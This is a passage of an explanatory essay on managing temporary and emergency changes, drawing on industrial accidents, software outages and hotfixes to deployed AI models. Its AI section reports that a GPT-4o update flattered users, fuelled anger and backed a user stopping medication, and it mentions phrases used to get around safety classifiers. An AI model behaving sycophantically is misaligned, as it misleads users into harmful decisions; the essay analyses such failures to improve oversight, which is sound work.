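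The owner then sets a precise end date, which should be based on the reason for the change. Here it allows five weeks for the supplier's promised delivery and a few days for the crew to fit the valve. Staff also record the change in the technical documents, operating manual and maintenance instructions, so that people on other shifts know which valve is installed.

The site also needs a reminder before a temporary change expires. The Joint Research Centre wants a specific procedure to check that the site keeps to the time limit. Removing the change may require a shutdown, so the reminder has to come early enough for someone to plan the work.

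When the date arrives, the site has three options:

- **Removal.** The crew fits the right valve, and someone formally checks that the plant is back in its earlier condition.
- **Extension.** The supplier is late, so the owner asks for more time and the change goes back for approval. The reviewers need to ask whether the wrong valve is still safe for the longer period, as well as why the right one is late.
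- **Permanent approval.** The site decides to keep the valve. It reviews the valve as a permanent change and updates the drawings and procedures to match.

The extension is the easiest step to abuse, because moving a date takes a minute, while removing a valve may take a day. The Joint Research Centre would allow only a fixed number of extensions, after which the site must reverse the change or treat it as permanent. However, its checklist for inspectors says that after expiry a change "will be removed or considered as permanent". A site could read this as permission to leave the change in place and call it permanent, so making a change permanent should require a new approval.

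Few of these sources set a numerical time limit for temporary changes. Mosaic, a fertilizer company, sets one in its *EHSS-Management of Change Program* (2024). HSE's *Temporary equipment offshore*, British guidance for inspectors of oil and gas installations, relies on repeated reviews instead.

| Source | Longest period allowed | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA (binding rule) | No number, only the "necessary time period" | Not specified |
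| Washington State | No number, but the employer must document the period | Not specified |
| Joint Research Centre | A precise limit for each change | Re-approved extensions up to a fixed number, then removal or permanent status |
| Mosaic | Six months | An extension if all reviewers and approvers agree, then removal or a new permanent change |
| HSE | No number | Periodic review of whether the equipment is still temporary |

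Regulators have a good reason not to set a fixed time limit for temporary changes. A week could be far too long to run without an alarm, while six months could be too short if a part takes a year to make. A company-wide limit of, say, six months is easier to enforce, since anyone can list the changes that have exceeded it, but people will tend to write "six months" on every form. It works better as a maximum, with each expiry date based on the job.

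One of HSE's cases shows how a temporary arrangement can stay in place too long even when it is maintained. An offshore installation used a high-pressure hose to supply water to its wells for weeks or months at a time. The hose hung from chain blocks and nylon slings, and crews replaced the slings every six months as routine maintenance, but nobody reviewed whether the hose should still be there. It had become a tripping hazard, it was exposed to damage, and its documents were out of date. HSE suggests that such prolonged use could be "an abuse of the temporary principle" and a cheap way to avoid proper engineering.

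### Flixborough under a six-month limit

The bypass at Flixborough failed 61 days after Nypro restarted the plant with it. A rule like Mosaic's would have allowed the bypass to stay in place for about four more months, so Nypro could have complied with the rule and still had the explosion.

Shortening a time limit reduces risk in proportion only if the danger is spread evenly over time, and at Flixborough it was probably greatest during start-ups. In such cases, it makes more sense for an approval to expire at a particular event than on a set date. If the approval for the bypass had expired at every shutdown, Nypro would have had to review the pipe after the shutdown of 29 May, before heating the plant again.

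Whether the review would have saved anyone depends on who did it. The managers who had approved the pipe in March would probably have approved it again, because it had since run for two months without trouble. A piping engineer might have noticed that it had no proper supports.

### A reused permission at Torrance

On 18 February 2015 an explosion tore apart a pollution-control device at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California. The US Chemical Safety Board's report *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) traces it partly to a temporary permission that managers had given for another job three years earlier.

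The device belonged to a unit that uses a fine-particle catalyst to break heavy oil into gasoline. The catalyst circulates between a reactor, which contains hydrocarbons, and a regenerator, which contains air. Gas from the regenerator passes through an expander, a machine with rotating blades, and later through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes catalyst dust with charged plates. These plates spark in normal operation, so operators have to keep hydrocarbons out of the air side.

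In 2012 the expander would not restart after a power cut, and staff needed to go inside it to find out why. Refinery rules normally required them to block the inlet with a solid metal disc first. Fitting one would have meant removing a section of pipe, which the company considered more hazardous than relying on a closed valve. Managers approved a variance, which CSB's *US Chemical Safety Board Finds Multiple Safety Deficiencies Led to February 2015* defines as "a written temporary deviation from normal operating procedures".

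The rest of the unit stayed on standby with hydrocarbons still in it. Two barriers kept hydrocarbons in the main column, where the unit separates its products, from flowing back to the air side. Steam kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the column, and a plug of catalyst sat on top of a closed slide valve between the reactor and the regenerator. The engineers who worked on the variance had agreed that both barriers were necessary, but the variance required the valve to be closed without mentioning the catalyst. It also set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour, and CSB found no analysis supporting that figure. The actual flow was between 6,500 and 7,000 pounds an hour, and the job was completed without incident.

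When the expander failed again in February 2015, one manager took the old variance to five others individually and asked for their approval. They held no formal meeting, and none of them considered whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012. In fact two things had changed:

- The slide valve had been in service for six years instead of three. Abrasive catalyst had worn away about 16 square inches of it, so it could no longer hold a plug.
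- A heat exchanger was leaking a light oil into the column, which roughly doubled the pressure there.

On the morning of the explosion, steam was escaping from an open flange where maintenance workers had to fit a disc. To make their work safer, operations management had the steam reduced, and the flow dropped to about 7,500 pounds an hour. That was nearly four times the minimum in the variance and more than had been enough in 2012, but this time the reactor's pressure fell below the column's. Hydrocarbons flowed back through the worn valve, reached the precipitator and exploded at 8.48. Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries suffered while running away, and a large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

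People at the refinery had come close to stopping the job. Notes from a management meeting include the question "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the variance?" An operator had asked whether the steam flow shouldn't be much higher than 2,000 pounds, and the supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

The approval for the 2012 work outlasted the work itself, so an end date for the work would have made no difference. An expiry date therefore has to cover the approval as well as the equipment, so that nobody can reuse an old form.

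But if the variance had lapsed in 2013, the managers could easily have issued a new one in 2015 with the same unexamined steam figure. The CSB's advice addresses this problem better than an expiry date does. Before a company reuses a saved deviation, the CSB wants it to confirm that the original conditions and technical assumptions still hold. If the 2012 form had listed "slide valve holding catalyst" and a maximum column pressure, the operators would have had clear grounds to stop that morning.

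The refinery had also postponed maintenance on two pieces of equipment. Its documents assumed that the slide valve would run for four to five years between overhauls, but the company extended this to more than six without evaluating the risk. The heat exchanger was due to be cleaned and inspected in September 2013, but a valve needed to isolate it would not close properly, so the company decided to keep it running until June 2015. The reused variance depended on both pieces of equipment, so each delay made it more dangerous, but nobody connected the delays to the variance.

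### Old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the loss. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

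The program, called Power Peg, was part of the software that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A counter shut it off once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

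In 2012 Knight wrote a new function for a program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. To turn the function on, the programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once turned on Power Peg. They meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, but the technician who installed the new software missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

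Seven servers handled the first morning's orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing counted the shares any more. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

From about 8.01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. During the crisis, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem much worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

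The SEC focused on the missing checks. It thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

Power Peg was not a temporary change, but an expiry date could still have helped, because Knight never finished withdrawing it. If Knight had made someone responsible in 2003 for deleting the code by a set date, there would have been none left to activate in 2012. Someone would also have had to check that the code was gone from every server. Knight planned to delete it in July 2012, but the plan failed because nobody made that check.

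### Prompt lines, filter rules and feature switches

AI companies can use the same expiry dates for temporary changes to their live systems, with some adjustments. For example, the pharmacy chatbot's system prompt has a temporary line, due to be removed on Friday, that tells the chatbot to refuse questions about doses. A system prompt has no field for the line's owner, reason or expiry date, and if the engineer types these into the prompt, they become part of the model's instructions. A separate register, with an entry for each temporary line, is a better place to record them.

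The entry also needs to name the model the engineer wrote the line for. A prompt line that corrects a fault in one model may be useless in the next, or harmful if the next model applies it more strictly. Similarly, the old instruction at Torrance was still in force after the equipment had changed. A good rule would be for a temporary line to expire on its date or when the model changes, whichever comes first. Outdated instructions also played a part in one of the Grok incidents of 2025.

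Filter rules pose a slightly different problem because they pile up. Suppose a safety team blocks a phrase that people are using to get around a safety classifier, then blocks a few more every week. A year later there may be several hundred rules, many for tricks that no longer work and some that block innocent questions. If nobody recorded when and why each rule was added, nobody dares to delete any because nobody knows which ones still matter, and the company has its own version of Kletz's E shift.

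Temporary rules that loosen a filter should expire sooner than rules that tighten one. An engineer might raise a blocking threshold for a few days because the filter is rejecting a hospital's legitimate questions. If everyone then forgets the change, the system keeps running with weaker protection, and users have no reason to complain. A forgotten rule that blocks too much is more likely to be noticed, because users will report it.

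A feature switch is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. Developers often use one to try something out, intending it to be temporary. Turning the switch off leaves the code in place, as Knight learned. To remove the change, the owner has to delete both the code and the setting, confirm that they are gone from every server, and make sure that nobody reuses the switch's name before then.

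Expiry dates are easier to enforce in software than in a chemical plant, where someone has to remove a temporary pipe by hand. A program can check every expiry date in the register each morning. When a change is due for removal, the program can warn its owner or block the next release until someone decides what to do. It can also remove the change automatically, though this is not always wise.

### When a protective fix reaches its date

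Suppose the pharmacy's system automatically deletes temporary prompt lines at midnight on Friday. The proper correction is late, and the owner is ill and hasn't seen the reminder. Everyone has followed the rule, but the deletion removes the customers' only protection, and on Saturday morning the chatbot starts recommending dangerous doses again.

Suppose an engineer switches off a safety classifier for a two-hour test and then goes home. Automatic expiry suits this case because the classifier comes back on without anyone having to remember it.

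When a temporary change expires, the system should default to whichever state is safer if nobody is paying attention. If the change weakened a protection, the system should normally restore it as soon as the time is up. If the change added a protection, that protection should stay in place after the date, and the expiry should trigger an urgent review.

Removing a line automatically can do much more expected harm than leaving it in, even when the fault it addresses has probably gone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a one in ten chance that the chatbot's fault is still there on Friday, and that a day without a needed line does 100 times as much harm as a day with an unneeded one. If an unneeded line does 1 unit of harm a day, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100, or 10 units a day, with automatic removal and 0.9 × 1, or 0.9 units a day, if the line stays. Automatic removal would be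 the better choice only if the chance that the fault remained were below about 1 in 100.

A protective fix that never lapses automatically will tend to become permanent, which is the problem OSHA warned about. It can also do harm while it is in place. For example, an AI system instructed to refuse all questions about doses will also turn away a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. So the review has to be hard to ignore. If the owner does not respond within a day, the question should go to someone more senior, and the company should count the delay as one of the limited number of extensions.

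The reviewer also has to treat removing a temporary change as another change. Knight's technicians brought back the code that was causing the losses when they returned seven servers to an earlier state they thought was safe. Before removing the line, the pharmacy can at least test a copy of the chatbot without it on the questions that caused the trouble.

Protective changes are sometimes hard to identify, and the person making the change may be badly placed to judge. At Torrance, managers cut the steam to protect the workers at the open flange, but this weakened the last barrier between the hydrocarbons and the sparks. Whoever approves a temporary change should therefore decide, when approving it, what happens if its expiry date passes without a decision, and write that on the form next to the date.

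## Emergency changes and review after the fact

An emergency change takes effect before the normal review is complete, so for hours or days people depend on something that nobody has fully checked. If a site forbade such changes, its staff would probably still make some. Clarke (2019), in *Common Failures in Management of Change*, draws on nearly 25 years of visiting plants as an insurance engineer. He warns that if every change needs the plant manager's signature on a paper form, operators may skip the procedure at night and on weekends because they fear a reprimand when the manager returns. The site then has no review or record of the change.

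### The emergency procedure at a plant

Sites can do some of the work in advance. The Joint Research Centre wants them to evaluate foreseeable emergencies, such as a loss of power, in their ordinary risk assessment. It also wants the change procedure to include special provisions for unforeseen events. The growing leak in the earlier example, where a crew fits the wrong type of valve at night, would be an unforeseen event.

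The crew first needs approval. Clarke accepts that some approvals can wait, but he asks each site to define who may approve a change outside working hours and which changes that person may not approve. He leaves the details to the site. A sensible rule might let a named duty manager approve a different valve by telephone, after talking to an engineer on call, but not the removal of a relief valve. A manager at home can't see the leak or the drawings, so the decision depends heavily on what the caller remembers to mention. The caller should write down the time, the reasons and exactly what the manager agreed to.

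Even an emergency change needs some hazard checks first. OSHA's list of matters to settle beforehand covers "any change", and so does California's accident-prevention rule, which trainers reproduced for the California CUPA Training Conference (2023). The US offshore rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) require companies to review all changes before implementing them. Read literally, these rules require someone to look for hazards before work starts, though an emergency procedure can shorten this first review and postpone the full one.

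Checking the valve might take ten minutes. The engineer would ask whether it can withstand the pressure and temperature, whether the liquid could get trapped inside it, and how the crew would isolate the pipe if it failed. Kletz suggested assuming that every valve will cut some equipment off from its protective device "until it has been proved innocent".

If the change disables a safety system, the site also needs another precaution to compensate. Clarke gives the example of an offshore platform that bans welding and similar work while one of its fire pumps is out of service. The engineer also needs to know what else is out of service, because several individually tolerable bypasses may together remove most of the protection. One company Clarke visited had mapped all its safety-critical systems, so its staff could see at once which others they must leave alone.

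For the full review that follows, Clarke wants the site to return to its normal approval process within a defined period, usually 24 hours. In *Management of Change*, the insurance broker Marsh (2023) asks plants that run around the clock to define how day staff will follow up an emergency change. In practice, the night crew's notes go to engineers who have the drawings and can consult other departments.

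If those engineers reject the valve, the crew has to remove it, or the site has to shut down that part of the plant until the crew can. The reviewers need to decide how to remove it safely and what protection to use in the meantime. It helps to treat every emergency change as temporary from the start, so that the valve stays only if someone decides to keep it.

People are also tempted to use an emergency route for ordinary changes. OSHA's training material lists adding such a route among the changes a site should review.

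### Changes made at night during a start-up

Kletz paid special attention to the start-up of new plants, when teams make many modifications under intense pressure. In one of his cases, a start-up team had an extra valve fitted because it might prevent backflow. The design contractor told the team the valve was unnecessary but did not warn that it was unsafe. During the start-up somebody closed the valve, exposing a row of heat exchangers to the full pressure upstream. The last exchanger, designed for 50 pounds per square inch, burst at 400 and caused a major fire.

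Under ICI's 1976 rules, a "modifications man" who was not subject to the pressures on the start-up team checked every modification it made. Kletz thought a member of the design team would often suit the job because he would know the reasons for the existing design. If the start-up team had to make a modification during the night, the modifications man checked it the next morning.

The rule limited the unchecked period to a few hours, which is short enough to catch a fault that develops slowly. It would not have saved the heat exchanger if someone had fitted the valve and closed it on the same night. A change that could cause an immediate disaster has to be checked before it is made, even if that means waking somebody up.

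Kletz also recommended that staff repeat the original design review of the relief valves about a year after start-up. At one plant that did this, staff found twelve cases in which the original assumptions no longer held, and they had to add, enlarge or move relief valves. For example, someone had added a second inlet pipe to a vessel, and the relief valve was too small for the flow through both. These problems arose even though the start-up team had known that modifications could be dangerous and had tried to trace the consequences of each one as they made it.

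Some of the twelve could not have shown up in a review of any single change. In one case, two valves meant to prevent backflow had corroded, and in another a pump produced 20 pounds per square inch more than its design pressure. A plant therefore still needs an occasional review of the whole plant, even if each emergency change is checked promptly.

### The nuclear emergency rule

An American nuclear plant operates under a license that includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and prescribe many procedures in detail. Until the early 1980s, the regulations did not let a plant depart from its license under any circumstances. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1982) proposed to change this because strict compliance could prevent operators from protecting the public.

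Its example came from the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A reactor of that type has accumulators, tanks that use compressed nitrogen to push water into the core if the pressure drops. During the accident the operators needed to isolate these tanks to keep nitrogen out of the core. Nobody had foreseen this need when the plant was licensed, and the technical specifications prohibited isolating the tanks.

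The exception, adopted in 1983, is in paragraphs (x) and (y) of regulation 10 CFR 50.54. Under the wording that NRC proposed, a plant may depart from its license if it meets all of these conditions:

- There is an emergency, and the action is reasonable.
- The action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
- No action within the license that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

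The NRC added that the exception did not apply when there was time to amend the license. These conditions are much stricter than the chemical industry's definitions of an emergency change, because they do not include financial loss.

Paragraph (y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator, someone NRC has licensed to direct the reactor's operators. Commissioner Gilinsky had argued for this level because, as he understood it, ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications. NRC's draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. These staff need neither a senior operator's license nor the agreement of someone who has one.

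This last point is a weakness, because rank does not guarantee technical knowledge. At Flixborough, the two most senior managers had no mechanical training. Under an earlier template from NEI, the industry's trade body, both the emergency director and a licensed senior operator had to give approval. The notice allows but does not require plants to keep this stricter arrangement, which seems better when both people are in the building.

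NRC staff do not have to agree to the action. A review group set up after Three Mile Island had recommended requiring their agreement, but the NRC declined. It thought that this requirement would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and that the NRC employee on site might not be qualified to judge.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the plant to notify NRC of any such departure from its technical specifications as soon as practical, and always within one hour. Its *Licensee event report system* also requires a written report within 60 days. The report must cover the state of the plant beforehand, any equipment already out of service that contributed, the times of events, the causes of any errors and the consequences for safety. It must also identify similar past events at the plant and name someone who can answer questions. A reader who understands reactors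 but doesn't know that plant must be able to follow the report, so an outsider can check the plant's reasoning.

NRC said it would review each use of the exception carefully and might not always agree with what the plant had done, but would take enforcement action only if the plant had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. The commissioners admitted that their proposal gave plants little guidance on which situations qualified and gave NRC's staff no standards for deciding when to enforce. Without such standards, a cautious operator may still hesitate to use the exception.

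### Emergency approval in computing

Organizations that run software often use a similar procedure. A committee called a change advisory board normally approves changes to live systems, and a smaller emergency board, or a few named people, can act between its meetings. Micro Focus' *Emergency Change (process ST 2.4)* reserves this route for repairing faults that seriously affect the business. An improvement goes through the normal process even if the business wants it immediately, though it may get high priority. Testing before an emergency change can be reduced, or in extreme cases omitted.

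Emergency changes can be approved quickly and still be checked and recorded. The University of Adelaide's *Emergency Change Management Process* lets the board approve changes by e-mail, and staff keep the correspondence with the request. The team that runs Isambard, a supercomputing service, expects its emergency board to check that there are clear plans for testing and undoing the change, where these are possible. If the board refuses a change, it records the reasons and any next steps.

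Open Access Policies' *Emergency Change Management Procedure*, a template for software companies, requires approval from an engineering lead and a member of the security team. The approval can be verbal, but the engineer has to record it. A colleague then quickly reviews the change before it goes live. Within three business days, the engineering and security teams hold a formal post-mortem, and the engineer completes the usual paperwork afterwards.

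| Procedure | Approval before the change | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke (plants in general) | Whoever the site authorizes outside working hours | Return to normal approval, usually within 24 hours |
| Kletz (ICI start-ups) | A competent manager and engineer | Check the next morning if made at night |
| NRC (nuclear plants) | A licensed senior operator or someone more senior | Notice within one hour, written report within 60 days |
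| Open Access Policies (software) | An engineering lead and a security team member | Post-mortem within three business days |

The deadlines differ partly because the follow-up serves different purposes. ICI's morning check was meant to show whether the plant was safe to keep running. A written report two months later is too late for that, but it can explain why the emergency happened and help other people avoid it. An organization needs both, because a good post-mortem doesn't excuse running a change unchecked for days beforehand.

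### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025, part of the network failed for about 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published its account of the outage the same day.

That week, researchers had disclosed a serious vulnerability in React Server Components, software used to build many websites. Cloudflare's filter holds part of each incoming request in memory while it checks for an attack. To protect more of its customers, the company began raising this memory limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Although the change was urgent, Cloudflare used a staged rollout, releasing it to a small share of users first.

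During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing filter rules did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off through a different system, which sent the setting to Cloudflare's whole network within seconds.

The setting was a killswitch, which makes the network skip a particular rule. Cloudflare had used killswitches before, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. The older version of its software correctly skipped the rule but then tried to read the results the rule would have produced, so it failed and returned an error page. The bug had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare's newer software, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake, was unaffected.

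The engineers made the change at 8.47 and it had spread fully by 8.48. Automated alerts led them to declare an incident at 8.50. They reversed the change at 9.11, and service was back to normal a minute later.

Cloudflare rolled out the urgent change in stages but sent the unimportant one everywhere at once. The engineers followed the standard procedure for killswitches, which did not require a staged rollout. The urgency of the first change may have made them want to finish the second quickly, but it did not justify skipping the stages. Since the alerts took only about three minutes to appear, a ten-minute trial on 1% of the servers would probably have revealed the fault. If those servers carried a typical mix of traffic, the trial would have affected about 0.3% of Cloudflare's traffic.

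On 18 November, another setting that spread across Cloudflare's whole network had caused an outage of more than two hours. The company's review of that outage identified a good way to prevent a repeat, but engineers were still working on it when the second outage happened 17 days later.

After the December outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. Its *Code Orange* (2025) promised that settings would go through the same staged rollout as new software, with automatic reversal if anything went wrong. It said near-instant deployment was often useful but "rarely necessary". In 2026 Cloudflare announced it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages.

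### When is it right to act first?

The argument for acting before the review has four premises: waiting is more dangerous than acting, there is no safe state in which to wait, someone can reverse the change, and the review will happen.

A simple comparison shows how they fit together. Let *h* be the expected harm from each hour of waiting and *T* the number of hours that the full review takes. Let *p* be the chance that the change has a serious fault which the review would have caught, and *D* the damage that the fault would do before someone corrected it. Acting first is then better if

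*h* × *T* > *p* × *D*.

Suppose the leaking valve does 1 unit of expected harm an hour and a full review would take ten hours, so waiting would do 10 units of expected harm. If the replacement has a 1 in 50 chance of a serious fault that would do 200 units of damage, fitting it before the review would do 4 units of expected harm. The crew should fit the valve now. But if the operators can isolate the pipe and reduce the harm to 0.1 units an hour, waiting would do only 1 unit, and the crew should wait for the review.

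At Three Mile Island, waiting for a license amendment would clearly have been more dangerous than acting. But a serious problem can still leave time for checks. Kletz wrote, "Modifications are rarely so urgent that we cannot STOP and THINK." Cloudflare released its protection against the React vulnerability in stages, even though attackers could have exploited the vulnerability at any moment.

The Flixborough restart does not qualify as an emergency change, because the plant was already shut down and in a safe holding state. In the formula, *h* was zero as far as safety was concerned, so no review would have taken long enough to justify restarting first. A nuclear reactor is different because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and operators have to keep cooling it. This is a good reason for nuclear regulators to allow exceptions that a chemical plant would seldom need.

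Reversing a change does not repair the damage it has already done. Nypro's staff could have unbolted the bypass at any time before it began to fail, but then they had only seconds. Cloudflare's engineers made their reversal 21 minutes after declaring the incident, and it spread in about a minute. According to Cloudflare, the delay was partly because its security controls kept staff from the tools they needed. Before relying on reversal, the person approving a change should ask whether someone would notice a fault, and have the access to undo the change, before it did serious harm.

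Failure of the last premise is the hardest to notice. Marsh describes a process plant where a pump's filter kept clogging, so staff wanted to monitor the pressure from the control room. To save time, they connected the new instrument with light tubing that did not meet engineering standards. They accepted the tubing because it was meant to be temporary, and nobody reviewed it. About three years later it ruptured, releasing combustible material at 360°C, and the fire destroyed the plant. Even if urgency had justified installing the tubing without a review, it could not have justified leaving it unreviewed for three years.

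### Does a late review only ratify the change?

A critic could accept all four premises and still object that a late review is mostly a formality. By the time the reviewers meet, the change is in place and nothing has gone wrong. Rejecting the change might require a shutdown and would embarrass the manager who approved it.

Reviewers have to decide both whether the person was right to act and whether the change is good enough to keep, and they are likely to confuse the two questions. If rejecting the change seems to condemn the person, sympathetic colleagues will keep it. NRC's standard helps separate these questions, because a plant can escape punishment for a reasonable action even when NRC disagrees with it. A plant manager could similarly thank the night crew for stopping the leak and have their valve removed the next day.

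The organization can also make emergency changes lapse automatically if nobody reviews them. Software can usually revert a change safely by itself, unless the change adds protection. A physical change, such as a new valve, can't be undone automatically, but the permission to operate with it can expire after 24 hours. A manager who wants to keep producing then has a strong reason to get the review done. However, the rule only guarantees that a review takes place, and the reviewers may still approve whatever they find.

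An independent reviewer addresses that weakness. Marsh considers it good practice for the person responsible for the risk assessment to be independent of the change, and ICI's modifications man had the same role. The reviewer also needs technical knowledge, since an outsider who didn't understand pipework would have approved the bypass too. ICI's repeat review is the best evidence that a late review can do more than approve what has already been done. It led to twelve changes to the relief valves on a plant that had already been running for a year.

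Managers can also count emergency changes, which Clarke recommends as an indicator of whether the procedure is working. Marsh suggests reporting the number every month. A rising count may mean that the plant is having more emergencies, or that people are using the emergency route to avoid the normal one. A low count may only mean that the night shift has stopped reporting its changes. Marsh therefore expects a site to report any change found outside the procedure as a near miss.

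A count of the emergency changes that reviewers reject or amend would also be useful. If a careful reviewer would object to about one in ten, the chance of approving 30 in a row would be about 4% (0.9^30). A site with that record may have staff who make unusually good changes, but its managers should ask someone from outside to review a few of the 30 again.

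## Hotfixes to deployed AI models

AI developers also make emergency changes before reviewing them. A hotfix is a quick correction that a developer applies directly to a live system, outside the normal release schedule. If a model is misbehaving, the developer can edit the system prompt, add or retune a safety classifier, roll back to an earlier model, switch off a feature, or withdraw the model.

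How much checking a developer skips for a hotfix depends on which checks it normally runs. In May 2025 OpenAI described its usual checks on an update to ChatGPT. Staff run the new version through large sets of test questions, and experienced testers spend hours talking to it. Safety evaluations cover malicious requests and sensitive subjects such as suicide. Finally, a small number of users try the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. A developer in a hurry would probably skip the A/B test first, because it needs time for real conversations to accumulate.

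### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published that description after its checks had failed to stop a bad update to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, users' earlier conversations and recent information. One change added a reward signal (a score that steers the model during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

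Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

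Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests required before a launch measured it. The model did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI launched the update despite a few testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

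The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether people liked the model's answers, and training had already pushed the model towards answers that people liked at the time.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone by Friday. Staff watched the reactions for two days and by Sunday saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They edited the system prompt late that night and started a full rollback on Monday.

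In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison called that statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer review of May 2 to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In that review, OpenAI still did not say how many testers had objected, how many users took part in the A/B test, or who made the final decision, and it did not estimate how many people had received harmful advice.

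### Editing the system prompt

A prompt edit is usually the quickest way to change a model's behavior while keeping the service running, and it takes effect in every new conversation. OpenAI said its Sunday-night edit quickly removed much of the harm, while the rollback did not finish until about Tuesday. The edit was a sensible stopgap until a more complete remedy was ready. OpenAI did not publish the wording or say how it tested the edit, and it almost certainly could not have run a normal A/B test in the few hours it had.

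The edit did not change the weights, so the model still tended to flatter, and the new instruction could only counter that tendency. A new instruction can also affect behavior that its author did not consider.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. The line told the model to use no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality in the evaluations it ran. After users complained, staff ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic deleted the line.

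This line was a planned change and got far more testing than a hotfix does. If weeks of testing missed the damage, an evening's testing would probably have missed it too. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to add a trial period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable. An engineer fixing an urgent fault won't have time for all of this, so the remaining tests would have to follow the next day.

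### What 300 clean conversations prove

Suppose an engineer edits the prompt of a chatbot that handles 10 million conversations a day. Before releasing the edit, she runs 300 test conversations, and none fails. These numbers are invented, but 300 is a reasonable number of tests for one evening.

Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of test conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often rule out a failure rate if it would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still in play satisfies

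(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the "rule of three", the failure rate could still be about 1% after 300 conversations without a failure. At 10 million conversations a day, that would be about 100,000 failures daily.

The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 would go undetected in 300 tests about 74% of the time (0.999^300), and it would then cause 10,000 failures a day. To bring the upper limit down to 100 failures a day, the engineer would need 300,000 test conversations with no failures.

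The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that whoever grades them recognizes a failure. Both are unlikely during an emergency. The engineer will mostly test variations of the complaint that prompted the fix, so she will learn little about how the new line affects answers on other subjects. Graders can also miss a failure, as when people in the A/B test of the GPT-4o update saw the flattery and approved of it.

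A slight loss of quality is harder to detect than an outright failure. Suppose a line added to the prompt lowers a model's score by three percentage points on 300 tasks, of which it normally solves half. If chance affects each result independently, two runs with the same prompt would typically differ by about four points, so comparing one run with each prompt would not reliably reveal the loss. An engineer would need more than 4,000 tasks with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

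A staged rollout helps because it tests the edit on real conversations. If the engineer releases the edit to 1% of users for an hour, it will affect about 4,200 conversations. A fault that occurs in 1% of those conversations would cause about 42 failures, compared with about 4,200 if everyone received the edit. Someone still has to notice those 42 failures before the edit is released more widely.

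### Rolling back to an earlier model

A developer rolls back a model by sending users' requests to a version it has kept from before the fault. This takes longer than editing a prompt if the developer has to move a whole service to different weights. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

Developers can reasonably do less testing before a rollback, because they have already seen the old version in use, but they should still check that it works with everything they have changed since. Knight Capital's losses grew when its staff restored old software without knowing what it would do with the new orders. A rollback also removes the good parts of an update. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o to remove its flattery, users also lost whatever improvements the update had made to the model's use of memory and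 recent information.

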